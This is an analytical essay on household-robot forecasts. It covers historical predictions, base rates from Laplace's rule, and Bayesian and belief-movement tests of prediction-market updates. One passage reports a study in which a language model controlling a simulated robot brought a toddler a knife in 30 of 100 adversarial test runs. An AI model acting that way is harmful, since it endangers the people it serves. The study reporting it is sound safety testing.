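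Self-driving cars are the best example in this history of a technology that arrived later than predicted. Brooks recalls that the public began to take the idea seriously after the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US government contest in which driverless cars drove through a mock town. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

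Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and to everybody in San Francisco in 2024. The first service took eight years instead of the five Brin predicted, and a service in several cities took twelve. Musk's date was wrong. Driverless taxis were two years away in 2018, but a sceptic could have concluded that they weren't coming because every deadline so far had been missed.

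If Levine's five years stretched in the same way, his robot housekeeper would arrive between 2033 and 2037. This estimate relies on a single case, so it is weak evidence. The case is also favourable, because the companies involved spent tens of billions of dollars on a product whose demand nobody doubted. Arctec and Rethink didn't have backers who would wait another eight years.

### A plot of past predictions

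*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, plots published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. The format comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of AI forecasts. Each dot is one prediction, with the year it was made on the horizontal axis and the predicted year of arrival on the vertical axis. Colours separate predictions by researchers, by industry and government, and by press and analysts. Faded dots are predictions whose target year hasn't yet arrived.

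Write $x$ for the year of the prediction and $y$ for the predicted year. If forecasters always said "ten years", the dots would lie along the line

$$y = x + 10,$$

so the robots would stay ten years away however long anyone waited. The heading of the plot makes this claim, that robotics is "always about a decade away". One example is a Wall Street analyst who told TIME in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years off. As a rule of thumb it is about right, although Bosworth said six years, Chin fifteen and Siciliano twenty.

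The plot is good evidence about what people say. It is much weaker evidence about how often robot forecasters are right, for two reasons.

Nobody yet sells a general household robot, so every prediction whose date has passed is wrong. Fifty such misses would all reflect the same event not happening, so they would not be fifty separate mistakes. If a good household robot had gone on sale in 2019, many of these predictions would have been right or nearly right.

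The other is selection, since people quote a minister's promise of a robot in every home for twenty years, but hardly anyone checks a routine sales forecast. For example, the Econlib article also cited a forecast from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) that people would add seven million personal robots by 2008 to the two million they had in 2004. That forecast covered vacuum cleaners and toys, so it doesn't belong on a plot of when general-purpose robots will arrive. Brooks's 2018 predictions don't fit on it either, because they were about what would not happen before a given year, though they have mostly held up.

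If wrong forecasts are easier to find than right ones, a collection of old forecasts can greatly understate how often forecasters were right. Suppose 100 people each made a forecast about home robots, and 40 were right. If a researcher finds half of the wrong forecasts but only a tenth of the right ones, the collection will contain 30 wrong forecasts and 4 right ones. Its success rate will be about 12%, compared with 40% for all the forecasts.

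The more mundane forecasts are also hard to check. IFR's *2.1 million domestic floor cleaning robots sold in 2023* and IDC's *Worldwide Smart Vacuum Market Shipped 18.5 Million Units in 2023* (2024) appear to describe the same market, but their totals differ by a factor of about nine. A forecast of five million would have been far too high by IFR's count and far too low by IDC's. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, doubts that more than 1% of the world's households own a robot. His figure is probably too low, since by IDC's count manufacturers shipped enough smart vacuums for almost 1% of households in 2023 alone.

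### What stopped each wave

| Wave | Main obstacle | Do VLAs help with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal robots, 1980s | Capability: they could do no useful chores | Yes, a great deal |
| Korea's network robots | Capability, and therefore demand | Yes, if people want the chores that robots can now do |
| PR2 | Cost and speed | Partly: they are faster and can use cheaper arms |
| Baxter | Precision, and competition from better arms | Partly: cameras can correct some errors, but precise work is still a weakness |
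| Google and Everyday Robots | Cost, and an owner that stopped paying | Only if they bring in revenue sooner |
| Self-driving cars (a delay) | Reliability in rare situations | Least of all, on present evidence |

The two waves aimed directly at families stopped mainly because the robots weren't capable enough, and capability is also where VLAs have made the biggest difference. Fowler's customers wanted a robot that washed dishes and clothes. Robots can now do parts of both jobs, though not yet dependably. Anyone who cites the 1980s against today's forecasts should acknowledge that change.

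Costs have also fallen for other reasons, such as cheaper motors and sensors. At $20,000, 1X's NEO costs less in real terms than a Gemini did, and it has arms and legs. In *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra, Asplund compares that price with the $10,000 to $12,000 a year that an American household pays a housekeeper. The comparison works only once the robot does a similar amount of work, and Asplund says NEO takes about five minutes to load three dishes.

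Reliability, which delayed self-driving cars, is the obstacle that VLAs have done least to remove. Kyle Vogt, who ran the self-driving company Cruise and now runs a home robot company, thinks, like Levine, that mistakes matter much less indoors. According to Asplund, Vogt thinks home robots need to succeed only 90% to 99% of the time, while cars need to succeed at least 99.999% of the time. By those figures, a car can fail at most a thousandth as often as a home robot.

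Those figures suit a robot that picks up toys, which Vogt's company plans to start with, better than one that does everything. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put language models in control of a simulated robot, and one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but parents wouldn't accept even one in a thousand. Vogt's percentages also lack a unit, and a robot that fails on 1% of chores is very different from one that fails on 1% of days.

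The Roomba, the one clear commercial success, had none of these problems. Launched by iRobot in 2002, it did one simple job at a low price, and missing a patch of carpet did no harm. Asplund puts sales at over 50 million. iRobot still filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, so a company's bankruptcy is weak evidence that its kind of robot failed.

### Turning the record into a base rate

A base rate is how often similar predictions or projects succeeded in the past. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. A simple way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, it gives the next case a chance of

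$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Because of the added numbers, a record of no successes does not imply that success is impossible. The table applies the rule to three groups of seven cases. A forecast succeeds if it came true by its date. A project or product succeeds if it reached ordinary use within about ten years of a convincing prototype.

| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
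| Dated forecasts of household robots | TIME's analyst, Cabet, Bosworth, Winkless, Korea's 2013 and 2020 targets, Siciliano's 2010 date for Korea and Japan | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Robot projects with a working prototype | RB Robots' vacuum cleaner, Korea's trial robots, PR2, Baxter, Everyday Robots, self-driving cars, Roomba | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Machine-learning products since 2012 | Photo search, speech recognition, translation, chatbots, coding agents, robotaxis, AI that replaces radiologists | 5 of 7 | 67% |

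The base rate for household robot predictions ranges from 11% to 67%, depending on the reference class, even before considering evidence from vision-language-action models. A forecaster's claim that "the base rate is terrible" therefore depends mostly on which reference class they chose.

None of the three lists is a fair sample. The seven forecasts come from only two waves. Counting each wave once gives no successes in two cases, for which Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 25%. Counting forecasts individually, adding one modest forecast that came true to the seven would have given 20%. The machine-learning list has the opposite bias, since successful products are easier to remember. Its five successes are also all software, which a company can copy for free and which doesn't have to handle physical objects.

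The projects with prototypes are the best starting point for an estimate because they had working machines, as today's companies do, and had to deal with customers and budgets. Their record suggests about a 22% chance that a robot able to do several chores will be an ordinary household product by 2035, ten years after π0.5 first worked in unfamiliar homes. This is a much easier target than Levine's housekeeper, and the date is five years later.

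### Is a learned controller different?

Optimists reply that a good demonstration of a VLA is evidence about many chores, whereas a demonstration of these prototypes was little evidence about any chore but the one shown. Berkeley's towel program was no use for socks, so each new chore meant starting again. A VLA learns a new chore from new recordings, keeps much of its existing ability, and can get better when somebody else improves the underlying language model.

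The reply that this wave is different is mostly right, but every earlier wave also had a reason to think so. In 1984 it was the personal computer, in 2005 broadband, and in 2012 a cheap and safe arm. Learning isn't entirely new either. Everyday Robots trained its machines to sort rubbish partly by trial and error, but it still closed. It lacked a model with broad knowledge of the world from web data, and RT-2's comparisons showed how much that knowledge helps in unfamiliar settings.

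A likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much the difference should matter. If ordinary household robots really are coming by 2035, it would be surprising not to have seen one controller doing chores in strangers' homes by now, so give that evidence a probability of 90%. If they aren't, companies might well have got this far and then stalled, as several did before. Call that 30%. The evidence is then three times as likely if the robots are coming. A 22% chance means odds of 2 to 7, and multiplying by three gives

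$$\frac{2}{7} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = \frac{6}{7},$$

or a chance of about 46%. Someone who thinks that companies would have got this far 45% of the time anyway should use a ratio of two, which gives 36%. Simply averaging the robot projects with the machine-learning products gives 44%. All of these numbers rest on judgement, but it is hard to find a reasonable set that leaves the chance at 22% or pushes it above 70%.

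The learned controller should roughly double the base rate for a robot that is useful around the house. It should raise the rate much less for a robot that a family can leave unattended for months, because viewers can hardly tell 95% reliability from 99.9% in videos of robots tidying bedrooms.

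## Whether the forecasts moved too far

To judge whether a forecast moved too far, we need to know how strong the news behind it would have to be. Bayes' rule gives the answer if we write probabilities as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a forecast moves from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the likelihood ratio $L$ that would justify the change satisfies

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = L \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

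The price on Manifold for a robot passing the coffee test before 2029 rose from 56% to 73%, so $L$ is about 2.1. Traders acted as if they had seen news that was 2.1 times as likely if a robot will pass in time as if none will. For the robot under $20,000, the price rose from 45% to 74%, so $L$ is about 3.5. For the reliable household robot, the price fell from 67% to 49%, so $L$ is about 0.47, which corresponds to news about twice as likely if no such robot arrives before 2030 as if one does.

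### Separating news from elapsed time

These ratios reflect both news and the shrinking time before each deadline. The next table removes the effect of time by comparing each later price with the price we would expect if only time had passed, assuming a constant chance per year.

| Question | Change | Ratio from the two prices | Expected from time alone | Ratio for the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
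| Coffee test before 2029 | 56% to 73% | 2.1 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Robot under $20,000 before 2030 | 45% to 74% | 3.5 | 39% | 4.5 |
| Reliable household robot before 2030 | 67% to 49% | 0.47 | 60% | 0.64 |

Small differences in these ratios mean little. In autumn 2025, one copy of the $20,000 forecast showed 41.9% with 70 forecasters, and another showed 45% with 71. That three-point change gives a ratio of 1.13.

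For the coffee test, a likelihood ratio of 2.7 is reasonable if the news was π0.7, which used an air fryer it had barely seen in training. A trader would get that ratio by giving such a result an 80% chance of appearing by spring 2026 if a robot was going to pass before 2029, and a 30% chance otherwise. But the traders who commented cited other developments, including SIMA 2, an agent that navigates virtual worlds. Finding the kitchen was already one of the easier steps, so SIMA 2 might justify a ratio of 1.2, which would raise the price from 50% to only 55%. The market moved about as far as the robot evidence warranted, though the traders' reasons may have been weaker.

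The change in the forecast on the $20,000 question requires the strongest news to justify it, but the question has two conditions, and much of the news could concern the easier one, price. Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 gave a 75% chance that a suitable robot would be cheap enough and a 60% chance that it could learn from video, for a combined 45%. If falling prices raise the first figure to 95%, the second has to rise only to 78% for the combined forecast to reach 74%. A large change in this forecast can therefore reflect a modest change of mind about what robots can do.

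Only bad news would justify the household robot's ratio of 0.64, such as an expected advance that didn't happen. A trader might have given a 45% chance that some robot would do one full chore to the required standard by December 2025 if a qualifying robot was on its way, and 15% if not. The lack of any such demonstration would then have a ratio of 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. But π0.5 had tidied unfamiliar homes in spring 2025, and that good news should have offset much of the bad.

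The starting price of 67% probably wasn't sensible, though the fall would look too large if it were. The rise from the 40% that a trader remembered from August 2024 to 49% in December 2025 gives a ratio of about 2 after adjusting for elapsed time. That is at the lower end of the two to three that π0.5 seemed to justify as evidence for useful household robots by 2035. Traders most likely became too optimistic in late 2024 and then corrected themselves.

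*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An overshoot of this kind would fit that pattern, since a launch video is weak evidence. One trader on the coffee question responded to a launch by predicting a pass in 2026, and a reply on Manifold pointed out that the company was still gathering training data in its first customers' homes.

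### The belief-movement test

Those judgements depend on how much each piece of news was worth, which people can dispute. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that avoids the dispute by looking only at the forecasts. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked on average:

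$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_{\text{start}}(1-p_{\text{start}}) - p_{\text{end}}(1-p_{\text{end}})\right].$$

People should change their minds only when they learn something, and learning should on average make them more certain. For example, a person forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16 (0.25 × 0.75). If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16 (the square of the change). If it lands heads, she rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second coin, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. The average movement is 3/16, equal to her starting uncertainty.

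The equality holds because a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of her own next change. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

$$(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}),$$

which averages zero if the next forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, in the sense that its expected value is $p_t$. Someone who keeps jumping to confident forecasts and then drifting back towards 50% will show too much movement.

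The four archived household prices on Manifold were 67%, 52%, 53% and 49%. Their movement is

$$0.15^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 0.024.$$

Uncertainty should have fallen by about that much, but it rose by 0.029, from 0.221 to 0.250. Overreaction would produce this pattern, but so would a perfectly rational trader's response to a run of bad news, and one series isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

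The movements are far too small to show that any of these forecasts moved too far. One of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas gives a rational forecaster who starts at 67% less than a 5% chance of a total movement above roughly 2.5. The household price would have had to go from 67% to 49% and back about 39 times to reach that. For pooled forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only if total movement is at least 3. The household market and the coffee, $20,000 and cook questions together total about 0.14.

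Proving that someone's forecast moved too little is even harder. Augenblick and Rabin, who measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecast, give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so an observer can go from 50% to certainty in many small steps whose squares add up to almost nothing. The forecast for a robot cook went from 27% to 26%. Forecasters might have neglected it, but the small change doesn't prove that they did.

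Applying the test to dates also requires knowing how uncertain the forecasters were. A five-year change is a bigger revision for someone who was sure of the date to within two years than for someone who thought the robot might take a century. So the size of the changes in the AI researcher surveys is not by itself evidence of overreaction.

The test can detect errors when there is more data. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over 3,000 people, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. In large sports-betting markets, movement was about right after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Robot markets have far fewer participants, so some excess movement would be unsurprising.

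### All the cases together

The table lists the cases discussed so far that have both an earlier and a later position. The last column gives the closest available evidence about reliability, which often comes from an easier task.

| Milestone | What counts | Before | After | Nearest reliability evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry, AI researchers | Folding as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2027 (median, 2022) | About half a year later in 2023, on a like-for-like comparison | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, with up to 200 seconds each |
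| LEGO, AI researchers | Any set, with unspecialised hardware | 2027 (median, 2022) | About 1.6 years later in 2023, on the same comparison | None in the main VLA releases |
| All occupations, AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every job | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | Not a measure of robots |
| Household robot before 2030 | Five chores in real homes, at most 5% failures | 67% (January 2025) | 49% (December 2025) | No household task past "validated in lab" |
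| Coffee test before 2029 | One cup in an unfamiliar home | 56% (November 2025) | 73% (May 2026) | 60% to 80% on new tasks |
| Robot cook before 2030 | At most 1% of dishes fail | 27% (October 2024) | 26% (summer 2025) | Cooking at "early research stage" |
| LEGO, Metaculus | As good as a kindergartner | September 2026 (December 2024) | March 2027 (late 2025) | None in the main VLA releases |
| Diaper-changing robot | On sale, reliable and safe | June 2040 (December 2024) | July 2041 (late 2025) | None in the main VLA releases |
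| Robot under $20,000 before 2030 | On sale and learns from video | 45% (late 2025) | 74% (July 2026) | Complex tasks still need teleoperation |
| Humanoids for domestic tasks | Number sold before 2031 | 4.7 million (2024) | 3.47 million (2025) | NEO needs a remote operator for most tasks |
| Robot housekeeper, Levine | Runs a house as well as a person | No date (2020) | About 2030 (2025) | Weave's interventions halved once |
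| Home robots, Holson | Arrival, not precisely defined | About 2040 (September 2025) | 2032 at the earliest (mid-2026) | 52% on chores from his list |
| Dexterous hands, 2018 prediction | Generally available | Not before 2030 | Unchanged (July 2026) | Plug inserted in 0 of 11 trials |

Forecasts rose most on questions that one success or a low price could settle, and fell or hardly moved on questions that limit failures or require safety. So most forecasters don't seem to have mistaken the ability to do many tasks for the ability to do them reliably. But the largest increases come from 2026 and most of the flat forecasts from 2025, so timing could explain part of the pattern.

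Price and breadth clearly mattered on the question about the $20,000 robot. Metaculus lists 14 factors for that question and labels 13 as raising the probability. Four concern Chinese support and manufacturing or low prices, and another four progress in learning. One of the 13 is that unreliable actuators (the motors that drive the joints) and safety certification will delay adoption, which would lower the probability. Reliability apparently got little attention on this question.

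General AI news seems to have moved forecasts on Manifold both down and up. Traders cited longer AI timelines for the household robot and SIMA 2 for the coffee test. By contrast, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues moved their date for AI in general earlier but hardly changed their date for laundry.

One Manifold trader set a better standard in advance. With about four and a half years left, he wrote that he would revise his robotics timelines if a robot did something useful outside an obviously staged lab demonstration. He added that people should be impressed by good performance in ["arbitrary, unexpected, or adversarial environments"]. By that standard, forecasters should have given some weight to π0.5 and almost none to an edited launch video.

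### Mistaking more tasks for fewer failures

An invented forecaster, Carla, shows what confusing breadth with reliability can cost. She thinks families will leave a robot alone once it succeeds at 99.9% of chores. The best robot does ten chores, each with 90% success, and she expects failures to halve every 18 months. If $q$ is the current failure rate, $q^*$ the target and $d$ the halving time, the wait is

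$$T = d \log_2\frac{q}{q^*} = 1.5 \times \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 10 \text{ years}.$$

Then a company releases a robot that does 40 chores, still with 90% success. Carla sees four times as many chores and feels that the robot is four times as good. She mistakenly cuts her estimate of its failure rate from 10% to 2.5%, although the actual rate hasn't changed. This shortens her predicted wait to seven years and moves her forecast from late 2036 to late 2033.

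A forecaster who mistakes a $k$-fold increase in tasks for a $k$-fold drop in failures shortens their forecast by $d\log_2 k$ years, where $d$ is the number of years they expect failures to take to halve. The error is therefore largest for people who expect reliability to improve slowly. If Carla thought failures took three years to halve, the same announcement would shorten her forecast by six years.

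Holson's forecast moved by about eight years after robots completed chores from his list, so it is the one most open to the suspicion that it moved too far. He had a better reason for the change than the length of the list. He learned that simple grippers could do jobs he had thought needed force sensors, which removes an obstacle and should bring the date forward. But a 52% success rate doesn't show how fast the remaining failures will disappear, and justifying an eight-year change requires some estimate of that.

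### The risk of moving too little

Carla could make a bigger mistake by ignoring the new robot. If the same general model that added 30 chores also lets developers halve failures every six months instead of every 18, her wait falls from ten years to about three years and four months. If she kept her old halving time, her forecast would be nearly seven years too late, more than twice the error she made by misreading the task list.

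Forecasters have made this kind of mistake with language models. AI researchers in one survey expected five milestones to take at least four years. ChatGPT met all five within months of the survey, according to the judges Alexander relied on.

Even people who expected rapid progress sometimes underestimated it. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for two difficult benchmarks, in machine learning and mathematics, were almost exactly right. But they expected the best model to score 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark, and it scored 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the total reached $30.4 billion.

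Adding years to expert forecasts would not have worked well in the past either. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) reports a Brier score of 0.19 for the experts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If the experts had expected every milestone to take 50% longer, they would have scored about 0.27.

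Robotics was an exception in that record, since Levermore found that it had progressed more slowly than the experts predicted. jessicata, who collects and checks predictions about AI more widely every year, also found that most of those about 2025 overestimated progress, though she noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists. Her collection includes a forecast by Gary Marcus that domestic humanoids in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". With a few weeks of the year left, that looks mostly right.

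The best reason to think robotics could now repeat the pattern of language models is that robots have begun to use those models directly. GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts at the RoboDojo tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in over 22%. This is strong evidence of progress in understanding rooms and requests, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people react too little to strong evidence. It is weaker evidence of progress in handling objects such as plates and plugs, where Astra still failed often.

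The later forecasts in the table all predate Astra, which came out in September 2026. The robot cook forecast and the two Metaculus dates for LEGO and diapers are the most likely to be out of date, because their latest figures are from 2025 and forecasters had hardly revised them by then. An updated cook forecast should probably be higher than the 26% figure adjusted only for elapsed time, but the 1% limit on failed dishes is still a good reason to keep it well below the forecasts for a first cup of coffee.
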